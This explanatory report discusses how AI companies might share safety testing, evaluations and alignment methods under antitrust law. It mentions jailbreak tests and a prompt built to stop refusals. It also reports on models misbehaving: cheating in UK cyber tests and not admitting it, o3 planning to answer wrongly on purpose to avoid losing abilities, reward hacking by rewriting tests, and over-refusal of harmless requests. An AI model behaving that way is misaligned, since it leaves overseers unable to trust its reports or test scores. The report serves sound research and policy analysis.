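The government made its own agreement with the industry on 29 September, when President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his name for AI in general). Two weeks earlier, he had called fears of catastrophe from AI "a hoax". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

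The commitments are voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

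These commitments cover how each company checks itself rather than what it tells the others, but they may still affect what the companies do together. The signatories have promised independent audits, and the Standards Authority, if launched, would certify independent auditors.

The three arrangements also include different companies. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the Accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but do not belong to the Forum. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in both and are also planning the Authority. Which companies count as frontier companies therefore depends on who draws up the list.

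### Do rivals need permission to talk about safety?

American law already protects some of this cooperation. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the National Cooperative Research Act, which Congress passed in 1984 with chipmakers in mind, could cover joint work on AI safety. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so two companies could rely on it to study a dangerous ability together, but probably not to agree to stop developing models that have it.

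Companies have also had less official advice since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines describing the kinds of collaboration they were unlikely to challenge. A company can still ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, though Felstead considers this more onerous.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption. Their bill would let AI companies share information about four subjects without breaking antitrust law:

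- loss of control over AI systems
- cyber threats
- biological threats
- attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data

The list is close to what Forum members already share, so the bill would mostly make existing conduct legally safer. It would not cover an agreement to slow down. The last subject on the list differs from the others because it protects the companies' property as well as the public. The same is true of the exchange of distillation methods that the Forum reportedly began in April.

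By mid-September the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Congress usually passes a defence bill each year, which improved the proposal's chances, but Bloomberg still considered any AI proposal unlikely to pass before the end of 2026. In mid-November antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create any exemption.

The companies disagreed about whether they needed a government waiver to talk to each other about safety. Amodei had asked for a narrow one, but Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety standards but said the company did not have to wait for a law or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

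The two companies may have been thinking partly of different activities. Amodei wanted the companies to set common safety standards and to limit how fast AI improves. He wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Talks about how to test a model carry much less legal risk than talks about when to release it.

Customers as well as officials can bring antitrust cases. Anyone who challenged the chief executives' public support for a slowdown would need to show that there was an agreement, since American courts do not usually infer one from similar public statements alone. OpenAI's disclosure that the companies had been talking for weeks might help their case, but it does not show that the talks were about speed.

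A case of that kind would concern an alleged agreement on how far each company will go, the sort of conduct that got the German carmakers into trouble, not jailbreaks or test methods. The companies might feel freer to talk about pace if they won, but if they lost, their lawyers might discourage even the exchanges that nobody had challenged.

### Pool safety or compete on it?

Felstead argues that AI companies should pool their safety testing and methods. Companies racing to release products may cut corners on safety, and each may do so mainly because it expects the others to. By testing models together, they can catch dangers that one company's own testers would miss. Exchanging methods saves them from repeating one another's work and improves safety most at the weakest company. Felstead expects the companies to keep competing on other strengths. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each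 other's released models in 2025.

Amodei has long described a different way to make the industry safer, which he calls a "race to the top". A company develops good safety methods and publishes them so that rivals can copy them. It also wins staff and customers by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on other companies to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he uses hiring to apply this pressure. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

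This is an interested party's account of his own success, and outsiders cannot check the recruiting story. In a more public example, Amodei promised in his September essay that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as its employees, including office passes and company laptops. Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and according to Amodei the Accord encouraged similar steps. Anthropic's promise seems to have influenced OpenAI, but it came at a time of intense public alarm, a few days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the technology, so OpenAI might have acted anyway.

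Amodei admits that staying ahead of rivals gives a company more influence but speeds up the whole field, which is a difficulty for his strategy. He also accepts that commercial pressure can make companies less careful.

The two positions differ most on whether safety should be a selling point. US airlines decided it should not, which made it easier for them to pool their records. AI companies do compete on safety to some extent, because a safeguard can change how the product behaves. A model that refuses more questions about chemistry is safer but less useful to a chemist. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict safeguards differs from Anthropic's. Altman thinks the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. When customers choose between companies based in part on how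 strict they are, safeguards at least partly fail the condition of low differentiation.

But companies can compete on safety and still share what they know about it. A company can even gain from giving away a safety method, because job applicants and customers may admire it for this. The race to the top depends on publication, so a company that kept its best safety methods secret to stay ahead would defeat the purpose of the race. The two positions therefore recommend the same thing for many kinds of safety work. The table takes forms of cooperation from Felstead's list and shows what each would gain from pooling.

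| Safety work | Can one company do it openly and alone? | What pooling would add |
|---|---|---|
| Developing safety methods | Yes. It publishes them and rivals can copy them | Exchange of work that companies will not publish |
| Testing models | Partly. Rivals can adopt its tests but may run them differently | Comparable results, and testers with no stake in the model |
| Reporting jailbreaks and near misses | Often not, because a public report could help attackers | A private channel for warnings |
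| Paying for computing power for safety tests | Yes, if it can afford to | Help for smaller developers |
| Pausing or slowing development | Yes, but rivals may overtake it | Confidence that the others will slow down too |

Publishing works well for the items at the top of the table. Competition helps least with the last row, slowing down, because a company that slows down alone takes all the losses and its rivals have a commercial reason not to follow. Amodei, the best-known advocate of competing on safety, committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but proposed that companies and governments agree on limits to the pace of progress. His second essay goes further and proposes a common minimum enforced by government, with laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed.

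### Collusion, exclusion and who gets to decide

Antitrust experts are wary of companies that want to restrict themselves for the public's sake. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned about a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". If the government's allegations were true, the American carmakers' smog agreement was an example.

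Another expert pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case. A professional society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. The expert worried that if officials started weighing lost competition against safety, they would soon have to weigh it against every other social goal.

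Most of the experts replied that existing law can deal with the problem. It allows companies to co-operate in limited ways for a good reason but forbids them to use that reason as a cover for collusion. They opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful, and one thought a standards body could operate under current law. This reply works best for exchanges of warnings and test methods. It works less well if companies must agree to slow down, because such an agreement restricts competition even if every company wants to prevent a disaster.

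Smaller developers complain instead that the large companies will write rules only large companies can follow. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can show they are able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, and members must help fund its safety work for at least three years. Sematech's minimum dues also kept small chipmakers out, but toolmakers eventually sold them the improved machines. Small AI developers have no similar way to buy the Forum's list of jailbreaks.

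The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It has reason to be selective, because some of its tools are too dangerous to publish. For example, a collection of prompts that defeat safeguards would be as useful to an attacker as to a small company trying to defend its model.

Open-weight developers have more to fear from standards. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that the Standards Authority will raise a new barrier to entry and leave these developers with little say in its rules. Even a rule that treats everyone alike could create such a barrier. If the Authority required companies to be able to withdraw a model after a serious incident, OpenAI could switch off its service within hours, but a developer whose model thousands of people had already downloaded could not comply.

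The Authority's supporters can reply that it would apply only to models above some threshold of ability, so most open-weight models would face no new burden. And if a model could help someone build a weapon, its developer's inability to recall it is a reason for concern, not an excuse. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on where the Authority sets the threshold and whether the evidence of danger is sound. Three companies that sell access to closed models would have a financial interest in how both questions are settled.

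Critics of self-regulation want somebody else to make those decisions. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that the companies have the deepest technical knowledge and should advise on the rules. But it wants a government authority to set mandatory standards, because developers could benefit from weak ones. Austin objects more broadly to a few executives and officials making these choices in private without answering to voters, and cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation.

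OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports a partial remedy, a project called Appia that will write open specifications for assessing AI systems. Anyone could read them, and outside assessors could use them to check whether a company meets a standard. Public access would let small developers see what they have to do, but it would not give them a vote.

Officials could also take part in the sharing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with the airlines. The Frontier Model Forum is exploring ways to share information with governments, but it argues that a firm that tells another company about a problem should not automatically have to report it to regulators, because that requirement would make firms share less with each other. That is probably true of minor problems and near misses. If serious problems were also exempt, a company's competitors could know more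 about the danger than the officials responsible for public safety.

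## Could AI evaluations be shared the way chipmakers shared measurement?

AI companies can share the software that runs their tests and the reasoning behind them about as easily as chipmakers shared calibration plates. Test questions, scores and elicitation methods are harder to share. A developer can improve its model's performance on a test by training it on the questions or very similar ones, whereas a line on a wafer stays the same width however many people know how to measure it.

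### The parts of a cyberattack test

A company about to release a model may want to know whether criminals could use it to break into business networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests for this. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 combined benchmark tasks, simulated network attacks and checks of the model's safeguards. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks from start to finish.

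Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI and how, such as a gang with little technical skill that wants to steal a company's customer records. The testers then build a set of tasks. In a typical cyber task, the model has to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a computer system that should be reachable only by breaking in. A grader decides whether the model succeeded. For a flag, the grader can be a simple program that compares two pieces of text, but open-ended answers need a person or another model as the grader.

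Elicitation can change the result greatly. If a model solves a task on 20 per cent of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, while a tester who allows ten will see at least one success about 89 per cent of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Better tools or extra training can also raise the success rate per attempt.

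The company compares the raw scores with a risk threshold, the level of ability at which it has promised to add protections or delay a release. Testers also try to get past the safeguards, since criminals will face them too.

The table applies the four conditions for sharing to each part. The ratings are judgements, and some are close calls.

| Part | Duplication | Leakage | Low differentiation | Separability | Suited to sharing? |
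|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes. Developers face the same attackers | Mostly. Security researchers publish attack methods | Yes | Yes. It is a written description | Yes |
| Task set | Yes. Practice networks are expensive to build | Yes, and leaks spoil the test | Partly. Good tasks are also training material | Yes. It is a set of files | Yes, but not in public |
| Grader | Yes | Partly. Firms publish some graders | Yes | Mostly. It may need adjusting for a rival's models | Yes |
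| Elicitation | Partly. Each model needs its own | Slow. Much of it is know-how | No. It gets more out of a model | No | Only in outline |
| Raw scores | Little. Each firm has different models | Partly. Outsiders can test released models | No. Customers compare scores | Mostly. Full records of a test reveal more | Through a neutral tester |
| Risk threshold | Yes | Yes. Firms publish safety policies | Partly. A strict one can delay a release | Yes | Yes, as a minimum |
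| Safeguards | Yes | Partly. Attackers find the weak points | Partly. They affect what users can do | Partly. Filters may depend on private user data | Weak points and general methods |

Threat models are most like wafer sizes, and elicitation is most like a process recipe. Companies can agree on a risk threshold only if each stays free to set a stricter one. Otherwise, they would repeat the German carmakers' agreement on tank sizes.

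### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models. Each company ran its own tests on models the other was already selling, so neither had to share its test set or reveal an unreleased model.

OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August, at the same time as Anthropic. It had tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, usually with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which customers use to send requests from their own software.

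| Area | What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Whether a model keeps a password secret when users try to trick it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 disguised versions | Models that reason step by step resisted most attempts; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more often |
| Invented facts | Factual questions, without access to the web | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused far less but invented more |
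| Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempted a model to break a rule or lie, run 100 times each | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "more permissive than we would expect" (quoted in heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*), while o3 resisted misuse best but refused too many harmless requests. A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, adds that no model was severely misaligned and that o3 did better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. The comparison with Opus 4 is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial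 reason to publish it.

Both companies kept their models' weights and training methods to themselves. They also did not measure dangerous abilities such as hacking in the exchange. OpenAI said it was studying what models tend to do, not how likely they were to cause harm in the real world.

The jailbreak results show how hard it is to use one company's tests on another's model. In one test, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked how to speak to applicants without breaking the law, and added instructions meant to stop the model from refusing. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 advised the landlord to judge every applicant by the same lawful criteria, and OpenAI's automatic grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI's researchers read through the answers and concluded that such errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and their own reasoning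 models. The grader misjudged answers from every model, but more often those from the Claude models.

OpenAI had also developed most of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as a strict comparison.

Chipmakers would have calibrated their instruments against a common reference before comparing results. AI companies could likewise share a set of harmless answers that people from several companies had already graded. Each company would run the set through its own grader and see where the grades differed from the human ones. Sharing the set would reveal nothing about anyone's models, and the check would have caught the landlord error.

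But the two companies also gained from testing differently, whereas chipmakers seldom gained from measuring differently. OpenAI said that many of Anthropic's tests matched its research priorities, and that less conventional ones, such as those on whistleblowing, were valuable because they covered situations it did not usually test. OpenAI would have learned less if both companies had used one standard set of tests.

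### The second round that did not happen

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, both wanted to repeat the joint tests on more subjects and future models, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. However, Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over its terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

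In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the proposed terms, as summarised in Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had API access only to the other's released models, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the idea for unknown reasons.

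Ehsan, who was writing for investors, suggests three obstacles to rivals testing each other's models. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks. It could also collect the model's answers and use them to distill the model. And a company that releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing may face much larger damages if something goes wrong.

Distillation seems the weakest of these explanations, since any paying customer can collect a released model's answers, and the draft terms barred the companies from keeping data. The liability argument is stronger, although a company's own testers can also create a written record of a danger. A rival's warning adds legal risk mainly when the company's own testers have missed the danger, which is also when the warning is most useful.

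Anthropic has continued to test rivals' models without an agreement. In the summer of 2026 it ran simulations designed to provoke harmful behaviour in AI agents, using models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as well as its own. Without an agreement, though, the tester can only study models already in use, and the other company has not promised to respond to the findings.

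### Tools that companies already share

AISI publishes Inspect, open-source software for running evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect has three main components: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. These correspond closely to the task set, elicitation method and grader. A company can therefore publish its tasks and scorer while keeping its best solver private, much as a chipmaker could adopt a standard format for factory software without revealing its recipes.

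Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software, automates a different kind of test. One AI agent invents a situation and plays the other people in it, the model under test responds, and a judging model checks the transcript for signs of bad conduct. A company can run Petri on an unreleased model and keep the results private, as chipmakers did with Sematech's cost-of-ownership formula.

The Frontier Model Forum shares written methods through technical reports on how its members assess dangerous abilities, set risk thresholds and arrange outside assessments. The reports are useful to a company building its first testing programme, but two companies can follow the same advice and still produce scores that can't be compared. OpenAI said after the 2025 exchange that more standardised testing software would make future rounds easier, and that independent evaluators, including the British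 and American government institutes, were especially useful for this.

### Why shared tests wear out

A public test can end up in the text that developers collect from the internet to train their next model. Suppose a model can solve 40 of a test's 100 tasks without seeing the answers, but its training data included the answers to 50 of the 100. If it remembers all 50 answers, it will solve those tasks and, on average, 20 of the others, for a score of 70. This error at least makes the model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous abilities, but it makes the model look safer than it is if the test measures good behaviour. Some testers put an unusual string of characters in their files so that developers can find and remove the files before training, but this works only if every copy keeps the string and every developer looks for it.

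Models can also find answers during the test. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to break the rules. Across 475 tests of each model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some models searched the web for answers, and others attacked systems that were not their targets. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. A grader that checks only whether the model found the flag would count a successful cheat as a successful attack, so two testers could report different scores on identical tasks if only one looked for cheating.

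Developers may deliberately train on a test or something close to it. A hacking task with an automatic grader is what a company needs for reinforcement learning, so a company that gives its task set to a rival is also giving away training material. If the rival trains on the tasks, they stop measuring what they were meant to. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this point about tests of behaviour. Companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, it says, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

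Unlike a wafer, a model may lower its own score. In one of OpenAI's scheming scenarios, o3 had reason to believe that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it did too well on a test. In its reasoning, it planned to get some questions wrong on purpose.

Scores also help sell models. A result that worries a security official may attract a company that wants an AI to find flaws in its own software. Even safety results have some promotional value. In its report on the 2025 exchange, OpenAI repeatedly mentioned improvements in GPT-5, which it had released too late for Anthropic to test. Companies that use scores to promote their models have an incentive to present small differences as important. With 475 runs for each model, the gap between GPT-5.4's cheating rate and GPT-5.6 Sol's could easily be due to chance, although the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably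 is not.

Elicitation is hard to share because engineers who work out which tools, prompts and extra training make a model better at breaking into networks have usually also learned something about making it better at programming. If a company published its full method, rivals could use it to improve their products, but if it published only a score, nobody could tell whether the testers had tried hard enough. OpenAI said that its familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison with Claude difficult, and Anthropic presumably had the same advantage with its models.

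Some results are also dangerous to publish. A complete record of a model breaking into a realistic network shows others how to repeat the attack. Companies can report that the attack succeeded without publishing the record, but other researchers then have to take their word for it.

### Neutral testers with private tests

Many of these problems would be smaller if a neutral organisation wrote the tests, kept them secret and ran them on every company's models. Developers could not train on questions they had never seen. The tester could use the same grader and rules on cheating for everyone, and show dangerous results only to the companies and officials who needed them. Like the chip research institute IMEC, it would have no competing product to sell.

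Keeping the questions secret is hard because a tester who runs a model through a company's API sends every question to that company's computers. The tester must either trust the company to delete the questions or run the model on its own machines, which requires the company to trust the tester with the weights. The abandoned OpenAI–Anthropic deal addressed a similar problem with a promise to keep no data. Testers can also replace their questions regularly, but a realistic practice network takes much longer to build than a list of questions.

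Small private test sets are also less precise. If a model solves half of 100 independent tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a rival model that solves 55 of them may be no better. A tester needs 400 such tasks to halve the error.

Companies also worry about security, because a model with its cyber safeguards removed could do serious damage if someone stole it from a tester. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without these safeguards. Rules like this are reasonable, but they may exclude small evaluators that can't afford the necessary security.

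A neutral tester also knows less than the developer about how to get the most from a model, so it may underestimate a dangerous ability. One way round this is to let outsiders check the developer's methods without publishing them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight gpt-oss models for dangerous abilities, recommended changes, and published a summary that included OpenAI's response. The methods can stay private this way, but the public has to rely on the reviewer's judgement. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) makes a related point in its title about companies' promises to admit outside evaluators.

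The public also has to believe that the testers are neutral. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risks. Several evaluators have joined the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for independence called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting work and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor of the company under test owns part of them, but does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them.

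Stricter rules could close those gaps, but Bak-Coleman's other objection is harder to answer. An evaluator that depends on a company for access to its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, whatever the evaluator discloses. Toolmakers depended on chipmakers in a similar way, but chipmakers wanted accurate measurements because a bad machine would have ruined their wafers. An AI company may benefit from a flattering result, especially if the harm from a dangerous model would fall mostly on other people.

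Compulsory testing would make it harder for companies to shut out an evaluator that criticises them. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But if each company could choose and pay its own auditor, lenient auditors might get more work. A regulator could avoid that by assigning the auditors itself and billing the companies.

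## Could interpretability and alignment methods be shared without giving away capabilities?

AI companies could share most interpretability tools and many general alignment methods without helping their rivals much. They would give away more by sharing the data and settings behind their alignment training, because training that makes a model behave well usually makes it a better product too. Companies are also starting to use interpretability in training, so some of it is harder to share than it was a few years ago.

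### Instruments and recipes

Interpretability tools are much like the instruments in a chip factory. Companies can use the same software and general methods, but they have to fit the tools to each of their models. A **probe** is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a concept is present, for example whether the model is treating a claim as false. A **sparse autoencoder** is a separate neural network that breaks the same activity into thousands of simpler features, which researchers then try to label.

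AI companies have already released some interpretability tools. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models. In 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. Researchers can run it on other developers' open-weight models, which reveals nothing about how Anthropic trained Claude.

Chipmakers shared instruments but kept most of their measurements private, and AI companies have similar reasons to do the same. A finding about an unreleased model may reveal what the model can do, or suggest a way to make models faster or cheaper.

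The comparison with chip equipment is weaker in two respects. Equipment suppliers sold to all chipmakers, but AI companies build many of their own interpretability tools, which reach rivals only if the company releases them. Models can also adapt to the tools used to inspect them, which wafers can't do. If a company rewards a model for scoring well on a probe, the model may learn to produce the right internal activity without changing its behavior, which would make the probe useless.

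Alignment training is closer to a process recipe. A company chooses example answers, writes instructions for the people or models that grade answers, and decides how strongly to reward each kind of behaviour. These choices affect one another. For instance, training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless ones, and engineers must then correct that without undoing the original training. They learn much of how to balance these choices by trial and error.

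A company can still publish the general idea, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. A rival can try the method with its own principles, data and model, much as chipmakers shared individual process steps and fitted them into their own recipes.

A chipmaker with a bad recipe mostly harms itself, because it makes fewer working chips, while an AI company with poor alignment training may release a model that harms other people. The public therefore loses more when a good alignment method stays secret than when a good chip recipe does.

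The table applies the four conditions for sharing, and its ratings are judgements. Companies can share general designs and known weak points of safeguards, the same result as when safeguards were considered as part of a cyberattack test.

| Work | Duplication | Leakage | Low differentiation | Separability | Suited to sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tools | Yes. Companies build similar software | Mostly. Researchers publish the methods | Yes. Customers do not see them | Yes. They run on open-weight models | Yes |
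| Interpretability findings | Partly. Some hold for most models | Slow, if the model is private | Partly. Some help to improve training | Partly. Details may reveal how a company trains | General findings and warnings |
| General alignment methods | Yes | Mostly. Researchers publish and change jobs | Partly. They can make a model more useful | Mostly. A rival can start from a description | Usually |
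| Alignment data and settings | Partly. Companies want different behaviour | Slow. Much of it is know-how | No. They shape the product | No. They depend on the rest of the training | No |

### Safety research that improved the product

Training from human feedback began partly as safety research and became central to commercial AI. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements when nobody could write down the goal precisely. Developers later applied it to language models. People pick the better of two answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score new answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

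*On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay about why companies withhold such work, uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as its example of research that is hard to classify. RLHF's inventors intended it for alignment, but it made chatbots practical, and the profits from chatbots paid for more capabilities research.

The method mixes safety with usefulness because the reward model gives one score for everything the raters liked, including accuracy, politeness and caution. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain the effect with a standard result:

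chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a plain answer or a flattering one, and the two are otherwise equally good. If the raters' liking for flattery adds 1 point to the flattering answer's reward, and β is 0.5, training makes that answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the plain one, so the model will flatter 88 per cent of the time. If the developer can measure flattery and subtract the extra point, the chance of flattery returns to 50 per cent.

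A company that gave its reward model to a rival would reveal both its safety preferences and its judgement of what makes a good product.

**Reward hacking** happens when a model scores highly without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a model rewarded when software passes its tests may rewrite the tests. Safety researchers worry that a more capable model will cheat in more dangerous ways, and customers object because their software is still broken. A reliable fix would be valuable to both groups, and the essay on closed-door research gives this as a reason a company might keep one to itself.

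Interpretability can help find such cheating. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AI agents that earned 0.02 points for each message sent during one phase of their task. The researchers found a feature that corresponded to sending duplicate messages, and the habit had spread to similar actions that earned nothing. They studied only one environment and did not try to correct the problem during training.

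Bhalla and colleagues also used interpretability to change what a model learns. They used sparse autoencoder features to compare the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, a public training dataset, and found that training on Dolci made a model easier to jailbreak. They then tested several remedies by planting unwanted traits, such as overconfidence, in 5 per cent of the data. One remedy added an instruction during training that asked for the trait, so that the model could link the trait to the instruction, which they removed afterwards. Another subtracted a score for the trait from the reward, as in the flattery example. Most of the remedies greatly reduced the traits, but a third remedy, deleting the affected words, worked less well for traits that ran through a whole answer.

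Bhalla and colleagues found that reversing the same techniques strengthened a trait. This let them strengthen a model's safeguards, but also make the model more playful or more formal, which is product design.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model to invent fewer facts, using probes as the reward. One pair of probes found factual claims in the model's answers and estimated which were false. The model then kept, withdrew or corrected each doubtful claim, and two more probes scored the result. The researchers ran these last two probes on the activity of the original model, not the one they were training, to make the probes harder to fool.

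The complete system invented 58 per cent fewer facts, and grading cost about a ninetieth as much as checking each correction with a stronger model and web searches. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself becoming more accurate. The rest came from corrections the system inserted or made while the model was in use, and the untrained model with the same monitoring achieved roughly half of the total improvement. Even so, a model that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell.

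Interpretability research also covers reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built from labelled features, which lets developers strengthen or weaken a particular preference. This model outperformed ordinary reward models on a range of alignment tasks. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for examining reward models and proposes running its checks during training, but does not yet test whether the library can predict which qualities a model will neglect.

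These teams published their methods, so anyone can copy them. A frontier AI company that applied them to its own data would learn which of its examples cause problems and how to fix them. That knowledge is part of the company's training recipe, even though the methods that produced it are shared.

### How closely safety scores follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in *Safetywashing*. They scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They then calculated the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and used it as each model's general ability score.

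Next, they ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, where a higher safety score always meant a safer model, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and –1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low.

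| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | –0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | –0.67 |
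| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | –0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested closely followed models' general ability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise this as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". How closely scores followed ability also depended on the metric. Two common ways to score how well a model judges its own uncertainty had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy on the same questions.

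If a safety score rises with general ability, research that raises the score may well be capabilities research labeled as safety research. The jailbreak result is more encouraging for sharing safeguards. More capable models were no better at refusing disguised requests, so a company presumably had to do separate work to improve refusals and could share that work without making a rival's model generally more capable.

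Resistance to attack did not stay separate from capabilities. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, the company's first model to reason in writing, reported that reasoning ability had directly improved resistance to attack. An early version of o1 responded safely to 93 per cent of the hardest harmful prompts, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also taught the model to reason about its safety rules, so reasoning alone may not account for all of the gain. Correlations between models also cannot show what a particular method would do to a particular model.

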